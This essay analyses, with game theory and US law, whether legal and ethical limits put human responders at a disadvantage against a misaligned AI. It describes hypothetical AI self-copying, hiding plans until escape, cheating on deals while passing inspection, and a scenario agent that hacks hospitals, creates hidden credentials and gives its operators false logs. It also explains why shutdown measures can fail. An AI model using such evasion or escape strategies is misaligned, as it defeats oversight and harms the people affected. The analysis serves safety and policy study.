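# Do Laws and Ethics Put Humans at a Disadvantage Against a Misaligned AI?

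## The argument and the terms it needs

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. AI safety researchers worry that a capable one might act against people, for example by copying itself to other computers, breaking into networks or resisting being switched off. The people who would have to stop it (engineers at the company that built it, regulators, police, judges, soldiers) work under laws, moral limits and due process, and often they cannot act until others agree. The AI might obey these constraints only when doing so suits its aims. Does that difference put humans at a disadvantage, and if so, how large is that disadvantage?

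In real conflicts, one side often follows rules that the other ignores. Police officers need a warrant to search a burglar's flat, for example, while the burglar breaks into other people's flats without permission. Chess is a familiar picture of a contest between people and machines, but it leaves out this difference. Both players move the same pieces under the same rules, and a strong program beats a person by choosing better moves. A program with access to the computer that stores the game could instead break the rules and win by editing the position.

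Chess may mislead in other ways, though people disagree about the direction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly and stay under human control, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that machines dominate chess because of their speed, which matters little in most real tasks. A commenter on the online post *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* thinks chess understates machines' advantage, because the physical world offers vastly more possible situations and acts than a chessboard, and people handle it about as well as a four-year-old playing a third game of chess. No measurement supports this intuition. But the number of possible acts is relevant here, because which acts an agent would refuse matters more when it has more to choose from.

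### Four steps

An agent's action space is everything it could physically do in a situation. Its effective action space is the part it would actually use, given its knowledge, rules and values. A hospital manager could physically unplug every ventilator in the building; the act lies in her action space and outside her effective one. In these terms the argument runs as follows:

1. Humans who respond to a misaligned AI will mostly keep to their rules.
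2. The AI will keep to those rules only when doing so serves its aims.
3. The AI's effective action space is therefore larger than the humans'.
4. The AI therefore has an advantage.

Steps 1 and 2 are factual claims about how two kinds of agent behave. Step 4 is a claim about strategy, that the side with more usable options does better. This is true in only some contests.

Step 3 adds a factual claim to steps 1 and 2. Let *A* be the set of acts an agent can physically perform, *K* the acts it knows how to carry out, and *R* the acts its rules and values allow. Its effective action space is the overlap of all three, *A* ∩ *K* ∩ *R*. An AI without rules is limited only by *A* ∩ *K*, so it has at least as many options as the same AI would have with rules. But it may still have fewer options than humans, whose *A* includes what they can do with armies, power stations and the building that houses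 the AI's computers. For example, an AI without scruples on one isolated server can do less than a scrupulous government can. Steps 1 and 2 therefore support only the narrower claim that rules reduce the humans' options and leave the AI's nearly intact. Whether that outweighs the humans' physical advantage depends on the case.

Much also depends on how misaligned the system is. Narayanan and Kapoor count an AI as misaligned when it acts against the intent of its developer or user, and they distinguish this from misuse, where a person with bad intentions directs the system. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), a law review article by a legal scholar and a philosopher, treats misalignment as a matter of degree. In its example, a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement at 80 percent. Step 2 is much more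 plausible for the 40 percent system than for the 80 percent one, which might follow many human rules for the same reasons that people do.

Misalignment is also different from loss of control, a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI, with potentially catastrophic results. This definition follows *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND. If a company detects a misaligned system and promptly switches it off, there has been misalignment but no loss of control.

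### How a rule binds

Rules restrict people in different ways, and what a rule costs in a contest depends on which kind it is.

A prohibition rules out an act altogether. Nobody may drive drunk, and no permit makes it lawful. A procedure allows an act once required steps are complete. A landlord may evict a tenant who has stopped paying rent, but only after giving notice and winning a court order. A consent requirement allows an act only if others agree. For example, one of two joint owners cannot sell a house until the other signs.

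A prohibition permanently removes an option. A procedure delays an action and sometimes removes surprise as well, since the tenant learns from the notice what is coming. A consent requirement also causes delay, and it can block the action entirely, because each person whose agreement is necessary can veto it.

An AI that ignores rules can get around prohibitions and procedures by acting without regard to them. Consent is harder to get around, because the need for it does not always come from law. Someone who wants to carry a piano upstairs needs a second person's help whatever the law says. If an AI needs a person to sign a lease or install a machine, that person can refuse, and the AI has to persuade, pay, deceive or threaten them. Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, lists similar methods in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022): manipulation, deception, blackmail,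 and sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. He also points out that a customer can generally rent server time without appearing in person, so an AI might only need to impersonate one.

### What would slow the humans

Two well-known arguments that humans could lose to AI give law and ethics almost no part in the outcome.

Karnofsky's case rests on the number of AIs that could be run. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each, over 1,000 times the number of people who work at Intel or Google. While their numbers grew, the copies would mostly behave well, but they would also look for a "headquarters", a site where they could run servers and factories safe from shutdown. Human allies could buy it for them. He thinks the authorities could find the danger very hard to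 detect and respond to because the site would officially be human property. Later the AIs there might have enough weapons and allies that humans would hesitate to attack, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

He does not discuss legal or ethical rules as a handicap. The example of the headquarters comes closest, since the law in many countries forbids searching private property on a hunch, but the obstacle he describes is concealment. Even a government without laws would hesitate to attack an armed site, out of prudence.

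Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *Can we just pull the plug?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), that companies are reluctant to turn off a source of revenue, and that a smarter-than-human AI would hide its plans until it had code running elsewhere. They write that when companies observed AIs planning to steal their own weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), the companies found a reason to dismiss each incident. This account does not depend on law either, since greed, inattention and a well-hidden plan would slow down a company even if it had no legal duties. If they are right, both arguments give reasons to expect an AI to have an advantage, but neither supports the claim that the advantage comes from rules.

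Salib and Goldstein offer better support for step 1. They argue that law would matter in a conflict between humans and AIs because it governs the individual people through whom humanity acts. They think a judge would be unlikely to depart from written law in a case about an AI, even if the judge saw that doing so would be wise for everyone. Even in quite dire conflicts, they expect law to have some effect on whether a government deploys its army at home. They also call legal change "slow and laborious". These are informed judgements about officials, not measurements. More concretely, Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. Without an agreed threshold, an official with ample powers may well wait to use them.

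Yet the law does not always restrain humans. Salib and Goldstein stress that owners may delete or reprogram their own software largely as they please, and that the state would take the owner's side if an AI resisted. Property law therefore barely limits what a developer can do to a misaligned AI that is still on the developer's computers. Legal constraints start to matter once the response affects other people's machines, money or homes.

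### Which reasons for keeping rules could reach an AI

People follow rules for some mixture of three reasons: they share the rule's purpose, they fear sanctions, or they need others to cooperate with them. A shopkeeper, for example, gives correct change because he thinks cheating is wrong, because he could be fined, and because customers who notice will go elsewhere. Step 2 assumes that none of these reasons would keep a misaligned AI following the rules once breaking them would serve it better.

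On shared purpose the assumption is nearly true by definition, with the exception already noted for systems that are only slightly misaligned.

Salib and Goldstein observe that AIs today have neither legal rights nor legal duties and so stand "functionally outside of the law". They argue that new duties backed by penalties would not deter AIs from attacking humans, and they illustrate this with a simple game. Humans and AIs each choose to attack the other or ignore it, where a human "attack" includes shutdown and retraining. If both ignore, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. A lone attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. Attacking gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does (5,000 against 3,000, or 1,000 against 0), so the AI expects humans to try to shut it down in any case, and the threat of a further penalty does not deter it. The economist George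 Stigler, whom they cite, made the same point about capital punishment, since someone who already faces execution has no heavier penalty to fear for a further crime. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but the argument depends on their order, which assumes that striking first beats defending. Salib and Goldstein accept that other assumptions would produce a different game.

Their result does not rule out that fear of shutdown itself could make an AI behave well. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario behave well for that reason, since humans could still attack the places where most of the servers are. The threat deters open rule-breaking as long as humans can carry it out and have not yet decided to. It also makes good behaviour hard to interpret, because an AI that is waiting for a chance to break the rules has the same clean record as one that will never break them.

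Narayanan and Kapoor would not rely on the AI having any reason to obey human rules. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, they write, the result would be "immediate shutdown and redesign". In their account, organisations give consequential work only to systems that have proved reliable at lesser work, and financial controls and safety regulations add further protection. They also expect market forces to help, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying. On this view, human rules are an advantage because they screen out unsafe machines. The argument concerns how AI comes into use, though, and is less helpful once a dangerous system has passed these checks.

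A system that behaves well in tests and badly afterwards could pass through it. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and note that developers can examine a system's internals. The incidents Yudkowsky and Soares describe are evidence against the word "immediate", since the companies saw a warning sign and kept their models running. But the reported excuses, that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived, may sometimes have been correct. A company's response to a bad test result is weak evidence of what it would do after a real theft.

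The sharpest disagreement is over the remaining point, the need for cooperation. Salib and Goldstein hold that trade with humans could be worth more to an AI than fighting them, and they would give AIs basic legal rights to make such trade possible. The blogger Guive, in *The case for AI property rights*, adds that by helping to strip humans of their property, an AI would weaken the system that protects its own and could be the next to lose out. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, also from the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that AIs could keep rules among themselves and leave humans out, much as people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking his hens' eggs. They add that AIs might be able to inspect one another's minds, and so would not need to judge each other's honesty by how they treat people. They compare human ownership of the world to a city whose laws put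 mice in charge of the human residents, an arrangement they would not expect to last.

The crux is whether humans have anything the AI needs or fears to lose. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that thinks so fast that people would look to it like little more than statues, and for such an AI their reply is strong. An AI of roughly human ability, which has to rent its servers and recruit its helpers, is in a much weaker position. It might well follow human rules only when that was useful, as in step 2, but find it useful most of the time.

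## When more options help a player and when they hurt

Step 4 of the argument is that the side with more usable options has the advantage. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, gives conditions under which this is true and others under which it is false.

Having more options can't hurt a player when nobody else is involved. A traveller who picks the best of ten flights loses nothing if the airline adds an eleventh, because the other ten are still on sale. In symbols, if a larger set of options *T* contains all of *S*, and *u* is the worth of each option to the chooser, then the maximum of *u* over *T* is at least as high as its maximum over *S*.

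This assumes that the chooser knows what each option is worth. A cook who mistakes an unlabelled jar of salt for sugar may put it in a cake, and would do better without the jar. People responding to an AI incident could make a similar mistake, because they might have only an hour to decide and no experience with the most drastic measures. A ban on a measure they wrongly expected to work would then help them.

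### Contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss

With an opponent, the best result depends on what the opponent does, so game theorists look at what a player can guarantee. The player may choose one option outright or choose among several at random with fixed probabilities, which is called a mix. Write *u*(*x*, *y*) for her average payoff when she plays mix *x* and the opponent replies with *y*. The worst case of each mix is the minimum over *y*, and her guaranteed value is the best of these worst cases:

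*v* = max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*)

If she gains an option, she can still use every mix she had before by giving the new option a probability of zero. Each of those mixes has the same worst case as before because the opponent's replies are the same. She now takes the maximum over a larger set, so *v* cannot fall. If the opponent gains an option instead, the minimum for each of her mixes is taken over more replies, so no worst case can improve and *v* cannot rise.

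*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) states both results as a lemma, which holds in any two-player game. Zero-sum games, where whatever one side gains the other loses, are special because a competent opponent can hold the player to exactly *v*. Her guaranteed value is then also the result she should expect, so extra options may help her but cannot hurt her.

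In this example, an AI running on its developer's computers wants to avoid shutdown. It can stay there and hide what it does, or it can spread to other people's computers. The responders can lawfully search the developer's systems or ask network companies to block suspicious traffic. A third response is illegal. The invented numbers below are the chances that the responders contain the AI.

| Response | AI hides | AI spreads |
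|---|---|---|
| Search (lawful) | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Block (lawful) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Forbidden response | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If the responders always search, the AI spreads and their chance of success is 0.2. If they always block, it hides and their chance is 0.3. They can do better by choosing between the two at random. When they search with probability *p*, their chance is 0.3 + 0.4*p* against an AI that hides and 0.6 − 0.4*p* against one that spreads. The smaller of these is the chance they can guarantee, and it is highest when the two are equal, at *p* = 0.375, where both are 0.45. No mix of the lawful responses guarantees more, because each has a 0.45 chance of success against an AI that hides half the time and spreads the other half.

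The forbidden response would raise the responders' guaranteed chance to 0.60, so the ban reduces that chance by 0.15. If the forbidden response gave only 0.4 in both columns, the ban would make no difference, since the lawful mix already guarantees more. A rule therefore hurts the responders only by as much as the best forbidden option would have added. A law could rule out a hundred measures that give 0.4 without making the AI any harder to contain, so the number of forbidden options alone is a poor measure of the disadvantage. How much the real forbidden measures would help is an empirical question.

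An option that looks poor alone may still help when mixed with others. For example, a forbidden response that gives 0.9 against hiding and 0.1 against spreading guarantees only 0.1 when used alone. But responders who use it about 27 percent of the time and block otherwise can guarantee slightly over 0.46, so banning it lowers that guarantee by about 0.01.

Rules can also hurt the responders by making them predictable, even when no response is banned. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) uses the game of matching pennies, in which each player picks heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. A player who picks at random averages 0, while one who must commit to heads or tails in view of the opponent gets −1 every time. If a procedure forced the responders in the table to announce a single lawful response in advance, their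 chance would drop from 0.45 to 0.30. In this example, a duty to give notice lowers their chance as much as the ban does.

The AI's freedom also hurts the humans. If the AI followed a rule against entering other people's computers, it could only hide, and the responders would have a 0.7 chance of succeeding by searching. The ban on the third response would then not hurt them, because that response has only a 0.6 chance of success.

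### Options that hurt the player who has them

Many dealings between people and AIs are not zero-sum. Both sides might lose if a power grid failed, and both might gain from a trade. In such a game, a new option still cannot lower a player's guaranteed value, but it can lower what she actually gets, because the other player knows about it and acts differently.

Leonardos and Melolidakis point to the Traveler's Dilemma, a game in which two travellers each claim between 2 and 100 for lost luggage. The airline pays both of them the lower claim, plus 2 for whoever made it and minus 2 for the other. If the first traveller can claim only 100, the second does best to claim 99, and the first receives 97. If the first can also claim any smaller amount, each has a reason to undercut the other by 1. The only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither gains by switching alone, is then for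 both to claim 2, so the first traveller receives 95 less with the 98 extra options than without them. In experiments people claim much more than 2, so the result describes perfectly calculating players better than real ones.

The economist Thomas Schelling based a theory of bargaining on the same effect. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published in 1960), he imagines a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The seller suspects that he would go higher, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows about the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

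This is a commitment because the buyer visibly gives up an option so that others will act differently. If the seller never learns of the bet, the buyer has only made himself less flexible. The seller might also pay the third person to cancel the bet. If the seller has bound himself to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale. In 1993, Schelling repeated his old summary in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that in bargaining "freedom may be freedom to capitulate".

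Laws can strengthen officials' bargaining position by making it harder for them to concede, as the bet does for the buyer. Schelling gives the example of a government negotiating over tariffs when a statute fixes its position and the other side can see that the legislature will not meet in time to change it. An AI might threaten to publish stolen medical records unless a hospital gives it more computing power. If the AI knows that the hospital's managers have no authority to agree, it has little reason to make the threat. Schelling notes that people are protected from extortion when they refuse to negotiate, cannot be reached or are unable to negotiate. The secret ballot protects voters in this way because a voter who cannot prove how she voted is a poor target for coercion.

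This protection depends on what the AI believes. If the AI expected the managers to find a way around the rule, it might make the threat anyway, and the managers could not then buy it off. Partial commitment may be even worse. According to *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (2022), a player with a limited ability to commit can end up with less than the lowest payoff she would get without committing. Human rules can therefore help people bargain with an AI, but only when the rules are firm and the AI understands them.

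### Trading with an AI that could cheat

A promise is a commitment made to the other party in a bargain, and people need one whenever an agreement leaves somebody a reason to cheat. Schelling observes that corporations have a legal "right" to be sued, which helps them because nobody would lend them money or sign contracts with them otherwise. A hostage has no such way to bind himself. His kidnapper might gladly release him in return for silence, but the hostage could still go to the police once he was free, so they can't make a deal that both would prefer.

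Suppose a human can make a deal with an AI or refuse. If they make a deal, the AI can keep it or cheat.

| Outcome | Human's payoff | AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 |
| Honest deal | 2 | 2 |
| Cheated deal | −1 | 3 |

Once there is a deal, an AI that cares only about these payoffs will cheat, because it gets 3 by cheating and 2 by being honest. A human who knows this expects −1 from dealing and 0 from refusing, so the human refuses and the AI gets 0. If the AI cannot cheat and the human knows it, they make an honest deal and the AI gets 2. The option to cheat would raise the AI's payoff from 2 to 3 if it already had a deal, but here it prevents the deal.

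The AI does best, getting 3, when it can cheat but the human wrongly believes it cannot. It does less well when it is bound not to cheat, and worst when the human knows it can. Step 4 therefore fails here if humans can tell whether the AI is able to cheat, and holds if they cannot.

A deal can be worthwhile for the human even if she is not certain that the AI cannot cheat. If she thinks the probability that it cannot cheat is *q*, a deal is worth 2*q* − (1 − *q*) to her on average, which is above zero when *q* is more than one third. An AI that could cheat would only have to keep her confidence above that level to get a deal. Now suppose that humans inspect the AI before each deal, have a probability *d* of detecting an AI that could cheat, and deal whenever they find nothing. An AI that could cheat then gets 3(1 − *d*) on average, while one that could not gets 2. The AI is therefore better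 off being unable to cheat if *d* is more than one third.

Both thresholds rise with the stakes. If a successful cheat gained the AI 20, humans would have to catch more than 90 percent of would-be cheats for the AI to be better off unable to cheat. If the human would lose 20 by being cheated, she should make the deal only if she is at least 91 percent sure the AI cannot cheat. An inspection good enough for small errands could be far too weak for a deal that gives an AI control of a factory.

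Schelling suggests dividing a large bargain into small ones. Instead of one deal worth 2, the human and the AI could make ten worth 0.2 each. An AI that cheats on the first deal gains 0.3 but loses the other nine, which together are worth 1.8 to it, while the human loses only 0.1. Dividing the bargain works as long as the AI values the later deals and does not know which one is the last. It does not work for things that people cannot hand over in pieces, such as the only password to a network.

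Humans face the reverse problem when they want the AI to trust them. Like the hostage, an owner who promises not to shut down a cooperative AI cannot bind herself to keep the promise, because the law lets owners delete software and the AI cannot take her to court. The lack of a rule binding humans is then an obstacle to a bargain that both sides might prefer.

### Whether humans can tell

People often judge one another by signs that are hard to fake. The economist Robert Frank argues in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) that a blush may embarrass a liar at the time, but that being known as someone who blushes can be a great advantage where trust matters. His model is about people, and an AI that writes text cannot blush. It could presumably also fake any outward sign of honesty that it learns to produce.

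A deposit is more reliable than a blush because it reduces the gain from cheating. In the game above, an AI that forfeited more than 1 by cheating would prefer to be honest. Bracht and Feltovich (2007), in *Efficiency in the trust game*, tested the idea on students at two English universities. An investor could keep two units of money or hand them to a second player, the allocator. If she handed them over, they grew to eight, and the allocator either split the eight evenly or kept everything. In some versions, the allocator first put money into escrow and lost it if he kept everything. Keeping everything brought him four more than splitting, so a deposit of six made cheating unprofitable, but a deposit of three did not.

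Without deposits, investors handed over their money 40 percent of the time, and allocators split the proceeds in 41 percent of those cases. With a deposit of six, investment rose to 92 percent when the allocator chose the deposit and to 100 percent when the experimenters imposed it. In both cases, at least 95 percent of allocators then split the proceeds. Allocators who could choose a deposit of six did so about three quarters of the time, so most of them saw the benefit of committing themselves in advance.

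The deposit of three is more worrying. When allocators could deposit at most three and did so, 59 percent of investors handed over their money. But only 39 percent of the allocators then split, slightly fewer than in the games without deposits, and investors needed 50 percent to break even. The investors had mistaken a weak deposit for a sign of good intentions. They learned from this mistake over the ten rounds, but people might not get ten rounds with a dangerous AI. The experiment also provides little evidence about how often an AI would cheat, since many of the students were honest even when it cost them money.

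It isn't clear what an AI could deposit. Salib and Goldstein point out that AIs have neither legal rights nor legal duties, so an AI lacks a corporation's power to be sued. Its developer could put up the money instead, but that would restrain the AI only if the AI cared about the developer's losses.

Without deposits, people tend to judge others by their past behaviour. *Pledging One's Trustworthiness through Gifts* reports that in experiments on trust, past behaviour has more influence than unenforceable promises. Relying on past behaviour is sensible between people who meet often, but much less safe with an AI, which may have behaved well only because it is waiting for a chance to misbehave.

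Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, distinguish two kinds of promise that differ in how hard they are to check. The first, which they call disarmament, is a promise not to take certain actions. Others can check it afterwards by looking at what happened, and a court or the loss of reputation can enforce it. The second is a promise that an agent acting on somebody's behalf has particular aims. Checking this, they write, seems to require a high degree of transparency into how the agent makes decisions. Such transparency is usually unavailable for people but may be partly available for an AI, since its developer can inspect the software. How well inspection reveals aims is an open research problem.

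Checking afterwards is also limited because the injured party discovers a broken promise only once the damage is done, and can then punish the AI only if it is still within reach. This limit matters more with AI than with most partners. For example, an AI's promise not to copy itself elsewhere is easy to state and perhaps easy to check, but breaking it may put the AI beyond punishment.

Better inspection would help an honest AI as well as the humans. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) studies games in which one player, the observer, can tell apart only some of the other's choices. The more choices the observer can distinguish, the more power the other player has to commit. The resulting gains can come in sudden jumps, both when the observer can distinguish almost nothing and when it can distinguish almost everything. If the same is true of dealings with AI, years of progress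 in inspection could change little, and then one more small improvement could make trade possible.

### Freedom from rules and skill at finding options

An AI may beat its responders because it breaks rules or because it is better at finding good moves, and it is easy to mistake the effect of skill for the effect of rule-breaking. In the terms used earlier, skill enlarges *K*, the set of acts the AI knows how to carry out, and freedom from the rules removes the limit *R*. Finding out what this freedom contributes requires comparing an AI that breaks the rules with an equally able AI that keeps them.

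Suppose that an AI that keeps the rules may hide but not spread. We can extend the containment example by comparing the original AI with a more able one, which halves the responders' chance of success in every entry of the table, and a less able one, which halves their chance of failure. The responders' guaranteed chances of success are then as follows.

| | Both sides keep the rules | Only the AI breaks them | Both sides break them |
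|---|---|---|---|
| Less able AI | 0.85 | 0.725 | 0.80 |
| Original AI | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| More able AI | 0.35 | 0.225 | 0.30 |

The asymmetry changes the likely winner only in the middle row, against the original AI. There, the responders are likely to win when both sides keep the rules, likely to lose when only the AI breaks them, and likely to win again if they may use the forbidden response. Whatever the rules, they are likely to beat the less able AI and lose to the more able one. The more able AI is also harder to contain when it keeps the rules (0.35) than the original AI is when it breaks them (0.45).

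In general, one-sided rules decide a contest that would be close without them. Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of AI copies would probably belong in the bottom row, where humans would not be favourites even if their laws were repealed. A scheming AI on one isolated server belongs in the top row. Still, a rule can matter without changing the favourite. Against the more able AI, the ban lowers the responders' chance by a quarter, from 0.30 to 0.225, which is a large loss when the stakes are catastrophic.

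The table probably understates how much the value of freedom from rules depends on an AI's skill. An AI gains nothing from being willing to break into a bank's computers if it does not know how. As AIs become able to do more, a rule-keeping AI has to refuse more of the acts it could carry out, so the gap between it and a rule-breaking AI is likely to widen.

Skill also affects how well an AI can hide that it is free to cheat. In the trading game, an AI that can cheat but fails to hide it gets 0, while one that can pass every inspection gets 3. An AI that people know is unable to cheat gets 2 whatever its skill, so this constraint would help the clumsy AI and hurt the skilled one.

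## What ordinary law costs people responding to an AI

A rule holds responders back only to the extent that the best option it takes away is better than the options that remain. To judge how much existing law holds them back, we therefore need to identify which useful acts it forbids, which it delays and which it allows only with other people's consent.

Suppose a security engineer at an American AI company discovers that one of its models has copied itself to a server in Ohio. The server belongs to a dental supplier that doesn't know the model is there. The engineer can immediately delete the model from her own company's computers. She has several ways to deal with the copy in Ohio, and United States law affects each differently.

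### Other people's machines

She could use the same security flaw as the AI to enter the dental supplier's server and delete the copy. But the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to enter or damage other people's computers without authorisation. It has no exception for private citizens who break in to remove something harmful. It does exempt lawfully authorised investigations by police and intelligence agencies, so the FBI could legally do the same thing if it followed the required procedure. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people can halt a running AI, Perez (2026) notes that an executive order of June 2026 told the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the Act against "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into computers. An engineer who sent a second AI agent after the escaped one might fit that description.

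The dental supplier could make the engineer's entry lawful by agreeing to it, and most owners would presumably want the AI removed. The ban is therefore an obstacle mainly when the owner is hard to find, suspicious or unwilling, which may be quite often. The engineer might know only the server's network address, and a stranger who calls a company to ask for access to its server sounds like a fraudster.

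She could also call the FBI. Its agents would normally need a search warrant under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, so they would have to persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime or property used to commit one. Since 2016, a single judge has been able to authorise remote searches of damaged computers in five or more federal districts. Judges can approve warrants by telephone, and agents may notify the owner afterwards, so the procedure can be quick and the search can still be a surprise. But the procedure was designed for investigating crimes, and an AI that acts alone may not commit one. The hacking law punishes people who act knowingly or intentionally, and it isn't clear whose intention counts when nobody meant to break in.

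Officials who want to take the server away, or keep it switched off, also have to respect the owner's property rights. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the federal government from depriving people of property without due process, which usually means the owner gets notice and a hearing first. Courts let officials act first and hold the hearing later when a warning would defeat the purpose or waiting would cause serious harm. An escaped AI would probably qualify for this exception, but someone would still have to write the application and convince a judge.

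Any such order must be directed at a person or firm that has to carry it out. A court cannot usefully order the AI itself to stop, so it has to find someone who controls the machine, such as the dental supplier, a data center or a network company. Private companies own most of this equipment in the United States. Perez argues that control over AI agents is so divided among firms that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) likewise reports that companies can turn off individual servers, but that a strong AI system runs across many computers and so cannot be shut off at a single point.

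If the server were in Serbia, an American warrant would have no force there. Agents who accessed it remotely might break Serbian law and infringe Serbia's sovereignty, which includes the exclusive right to enforce laws on its territory. They would normally ask the Serbian authorities for help, but a formal request can take months, and Serbia could refuse.

Part of the difficulty comes from gaps in the law. Officials generally need a law that authorises what they do, whereas private people may do anything the law does not forbid. Perez finds that US law does not settle who may halt a running AI, what evidence they need or who reviews the decision. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, calls similar questions about AI shutdowns "dangerously unclear". An official in this position may break a rule by acting but breaks none by waiting, so the gap can have much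 the same effect as a prohibition, even though no legislature chose to impose one.

### A ladder of responses

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab in October 2026, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues examine whether American authorities could stop an escaped AI by cutting its electricity. They treat this as a last resort because it is the most costly and least precise response.

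| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the AI | Developer, deployer | The AI conceals its activity, or nobody watches carefully enough |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | It holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on computers outside the developer's control |
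| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order could help but takes time |
| 5 | Compel network companies to disconnect it | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operators | Responders must reach many private firms and block every path, using legal powers that are ill-suited, untested or both |
| 6 | Cut power from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

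The deployer is the firm that puts the model to use. Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that give access to accounts. Transit providers carry data between networks, and internet exchanges are sites where networks connect to one another. Colocation operators rent out space for other firms' computers.

Law has little to do with the first two rungs. A responder with no legal duties would still miss an AI that hid well, and could not revoke a password she didn't know existed. Colgan and colleagues see early signs of both problems in AI agents, which may have been able to get around monitoring in tests and have acquired and used credentials unknown to their operators. On rung 3, law starts to matter when copies reach other people's machines. It matters most on rungs 4 and 5, where private firms can insist on a court order before acting. A government without laws could send soldiers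 to the building instead, and to the backup generators on rung 6, but only if it knew which building to go to.

To illustrate the problem, the paper describes a moderately capable system. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading AI model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data center. The license limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the model's developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware, so rung 3 fails.

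Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship, and nobody has a complete list of them, so rung 2 also fails. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders. It gives the firm false logs throughout, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

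Colgan and colleagues chose a case of this size because they think people might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened. Their agent is dangerous, but it runs on hardware that people could identify and reach. The contest is therefore close enough that rules that bind only one side can change who wins.

They conclude that if the United States decided tomorrow to cut power to an escaped AI, neither federal nor state officials could do it quickly within the law. If private firms did not act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown would be through the courts, and cutting power from the grid would be a weak backstop at best. They identify five ways an order could fail, including difficulty locating the AI, backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties. They also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a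 system and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

Finding the AI is hard partly because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. An escaped system could therefore run at sites that are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judged that governments could already track shipments of AI chips through manufacturers and distributors. They gave chips that securely report their own location a low readiness rating, which they use for technologies without a working prototype. Shipment records would help find a large data center, but probably not a few rented machines inside one.

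Backup power is a physical obstacle to shutting down a data center. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running. The electricity system relies on this ability. The National's *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Department of Energy issued an order allowing a grid operator to direct data centers to switch to their own generators if necessary. The department estimated that the country had 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation. Cutting a data center's grid connection would start its generators, so responders would also need authority over the generators or their fuel.

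A capable AI could make this many rungs fail together by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge. Colgan and colleagues list four ways the rungs could fail: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI has compromised the developer's systems, or nobody can agree quickly enough that the AI is out of control. If each had a one in ten chance and they were independent, all four would occur together once in 10,000 cases, but they are not independent, because the same AI could cause each of them. According to the paper, a hostile system would try to bring about all four at once.

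Nobody has tested such a shutdown order, so the conclusion is a judgement about how the legal powers would work. It also covers only electricity. Even a perfect legal power to cut electricity would achieve little against an AI that can move to new computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order, and the conclusion leaves out such AIs.

Perez offers broader evidence on how often the legal means to stop an AI are missing. Two language models from different laboratories sorted some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, of which the analysis kept 1,213. In about 80 percent of these, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. This is evidence against law being the main obstacle with the systems that most resemble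 an escaped AI. However, the incidents cover AI harm in general and may be a poor guide to a system that actively resists.

### Six weeks in 2021

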